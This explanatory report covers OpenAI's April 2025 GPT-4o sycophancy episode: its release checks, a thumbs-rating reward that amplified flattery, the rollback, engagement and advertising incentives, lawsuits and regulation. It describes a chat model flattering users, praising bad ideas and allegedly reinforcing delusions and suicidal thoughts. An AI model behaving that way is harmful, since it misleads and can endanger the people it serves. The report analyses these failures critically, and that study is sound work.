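In April 2025, users in a live test liked an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but some of OpenAI's own expert testers felt that something was wrong with it. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on 25 April. On 28 April it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

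OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported the same events for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously. Only the Times reports that return visits played a part in the decision.

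### Four kinds of check

OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into a single candidate.

The candidate then went through four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the candidate at length and judged whether it seemed helpful and respectful. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, mainly to track progress. Finally, a small A/B test measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

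None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety evaluations were unlikely to find it by accident, because a person who shares a bad business plan and gets praise for it isn't malicious. OpenAI could have avoided this gap, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

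### Thumbs as a reward

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so these ratings are useful. But user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift towards flattery. It also believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

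Invented numbers show how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

$$R_{\text{candid}}=0.7-0.2w,\qquad R_{\text{flattering}}=0.5+0.3w$$

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. At w = 0.3, the candid reply scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.59, while at w = 0.5 they score 0.60 and 0.65. A moderate change in the weights can therefore change which reply training favours, even though both rewards score each reply as before. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

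### Users against testers

According to OpenAI, the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these impressions, and chose to release it because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

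According to interviews by The New York Times, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of a version staff came to call HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits already mattered to the company. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, when some colleagues saw no reason to care whether people used the product. OpenAI's explanation lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but doesn't mention daily return.

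The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. According to the newspaper's sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement if the discussion never became a formal test result, but it suggests an objection more specific than unease about style. The newspaper also places the team's check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI lists spot checks before it. If the newspaper's order is right, the team objected to HH after it had already won the A/B test.

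Neither account includes the number of users in the test, the size of the rise in daily return or the margin of error, so the measured gain may have been large or barely significant.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints followed at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

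The A/B test may have measured users' approval correctly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and neither account includes a survey of everyone else. Praise may also please the person who receives it but seem absurd to others who see the same praise given to a soggy cereal cafe. The rollback shows that a model can pass its developer's release test and be unacceptable to that developer three days later. It doesn't show that most users disliked the model, and if most liked it, a larger A/B test would have given the same result.

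The rollback also left part of the problem in place. The newspaper reports that the restored version, known internally as GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too, although OpenAI wrote that it gave "more balanced responses". Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test compares a candidate with the version already in use, so it can't reveal a fault that both share.

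### How much each change contributed

The update combined the thumbs reward with changes to memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have added to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the newspaper's simpler account, OpenAI's teams found that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

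Testing changes separately can easily miss their combined effect. Suppose training scores a flattering reply 2.5 points below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 1 point. The flattering reply is still 1.5 points behind after any one change and half a point behind after any two, so each change and each pair looks safe. All three together put it half a point ahead. Removing any one of them would prevent the failure, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause.

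To estimate the separate effects, OpenAI would have to train a version with every combination of changes, or eight versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten. Neither account describes such an experiment. The case is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's release decision than about the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues deliberately varied the feedback in their simulations, which are more informative about that effect, though the users were artificial.

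### Behaviour as grounds for blocking a release

OpenAI responded by changing its conditions for releasing a model. It promised to block releases over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and faults of personality, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, offer some users an opt-in early trial of new versions, and publish known limitations with each update. Under the new process a model has to satisfy both users and testers, whereas previously users' approval could outweigh testers' doubts.

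Giving testers a veto also has risks, because they can be wrong. In Google's test of conversations about animals, paid evaluators gave their highest rating to the model that did worst with the public. OpenAI's commitment sets no threshold for how many testers must object, or how strongly, before a release stops. The company could honour it and still repeat its decision if managers considered the objections minor.

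Even with better measures of approval, an A/B test would also have trouble detecting rare harms. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and afterwards analysed a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These figures don't establish that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. In an A/B test with 100,000 users per group, 0.07% is 70 people. If a new version raised the number to 84, the difference would be only 1.1 standard errors. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise of that size would take about 570,000 users per group.

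OpenAI would also have to look for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was not yet doing so when the sycophantic versions were in use.

### Return visits after the rollback

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, rejects "time spent or clicks" as the measure of success and puts more weight on whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had changed how it used feedback.

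In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable when someone uses ChatGPT to understand lab results. But according to the newspaper's sources, users were also more likely to return to HH, so the model OpenAI had just withdrawn would have passed a test based on return visits. OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it measures whether users did what they came for, or which measure it follows when the two conflict.

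The release of GPT-5 soon tested this. Some users found it cold and protested at losing GPT-4o. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers, and Altman said that the number of people using it would help determine when to retire it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that OpenAI had set the retirement date for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The article puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, though The New York Times wrote of hundreds of millions. The share understates how many people might have wanted GPT-4o, since free users couldn't choose it. It also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who did choose it, one of whom wrote that only GPT-4o had made its declarations of love feel real.

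In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, as four people with access to the company's Slack told the newspaper. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This goal gives every team a reason to favour the version that brings more people back, but it doesn't show that OpenAI made daily use a condition for releasing a model, since a company can also reach such a goal by attracting new customers or making the service faster.

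Two months later, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Adverts and the chat model

The postponement was short. In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. It began tests on 9 February with adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. By August, it had also launched adverts in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it decided to expand because adverts had not affected its measures of users' trust, users dismissed few of them, and their relevance was improving. These measures would be sensible guardrails, but the company published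 no figures for them.

ChatGPT now contains two systems that could learn from clicks, one that writes the answer and one that picks the advert below it. Clicks clearly affect the choice of adverts. If personalisation is on, a user's past interactions with adverts help select later ones, and since May 2026 advertisers have been able to pay by the click. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), which announced this option, called a click a potentially "meaningful signal" that an advert was relevant and helped someone move forward.

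OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that adverts run on systems separate from the chat model and that clicking one adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory of the user. It doesn't say whether records of those clicks can be used to train the chat model. OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness suggests that they aren't, but that is an inference from a general principle.

Advertising can affect the choice of chat model even if the model is never trained on clicks. Adverts appear below replies, so more conversations mean more places to show them. If two chat models are equally helpful but one brings people back more often, that one earns more. The promise not to optimise for time spent doesn't cover this case, because a person can return every day for a minute. Communicate reported that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has questioned whether the company's principles will last,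 given its strong commercial incentives.

There is a good argument for adverts. They pay for a free service that many people couldn't otherwise afford, and a chatbot that lost users' trust would soon lose its advertisers too. Users who dislike adverts can pay for a plan without them or accept lower usage limits on the free plan.

Advertisers have reason to distrust clicks. A visit from a ChatGPT advert earned shops only 36% as much as one from a Google search advert, according to figures in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). To match the return on Google's adverts, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26, less than a sixth of the $1.72 that one advertiser paid. *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (Osmundson, 2026) advises businesses to judge adverts by qualified leads and sales, because cheap clicks can mislead. OpenAI now offers tools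 that report purchases and sign-ups after a click, so advertisers can check what their clicks led to. Few developers of dialogue policies have made a similar check in their published work.

### Claims in court

Plaintiffs in the United States have turned the criticism of engagement into legal claims. In February 2026, a California court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that the company released it without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design". Coordination groups similar cases for efficiency and is not a ruling on fault.

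More suits followed. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over a user's suicide, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o specifically to encourage engagement and sycophantic conversation. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and said it expected them to join the coordinated cases.

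OpenAI denies responsibility for the suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in April 2025. According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of service and ignored its repeated suggestions to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had not addressed the claim that it rushed GPT-4o to market.

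The courts have not decided these disputes. A Mondaq review of product-liability cases found in early 2026 that the court in the Raine case had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether its product was defective or whether the product caused the death. An earlier case against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai, settled before the court reached the merits. The Daily Journal reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt another wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, but that ruling concerned whether the suit could proceed alongside a similar state-court case.

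Causation will be hard to prove. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. That count can't show how many would have had a crisis anyway. HH is also a poor explanation for some claims, since it was in general use for only a few days. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released. Internal messages about HH could show what OpenAI knew about sycophancy by late April, but a plaintiff would still have to connect the version a person used to what happened to them.

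### Regulators and legislatures

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a study of companion chatbots and sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer questions, including how it makes money from user engagement. The FTC used its power to conduct wide-ranging studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so receiving an order does not mean a company is accused of wrongdoing.

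As of June 2026, the FTC had not published a report on its study of the chatbot industry. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had warned that such studies often take years to produce a public report. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, that the study could give lawmakers evidence in a debate that had relied on anecdotes. It will also inform the agency's enforcement. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC has since demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation of safety incidents.

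State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. By June 2026, according to MLex (2026), at least seven states had enacted limits on how chatbots interact with minors, among them California, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. More than 35 had introduced or enacted restrictions meant to stop companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm or sexual content. Some of these bills may never pass, and enacted laws may take effect only later. Such laws can prohibit particular replies or tactics, but a company could obey them and still release whichever version brings the most adults back each day.

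Virginia considered two chatbot bills in 2026, one about companion chatbots and minors, and sent both to a legislative commission for study. The resulting paper, JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), sets out options for future laws, including more transparency about how chatbots work and default settings that protect privacy.
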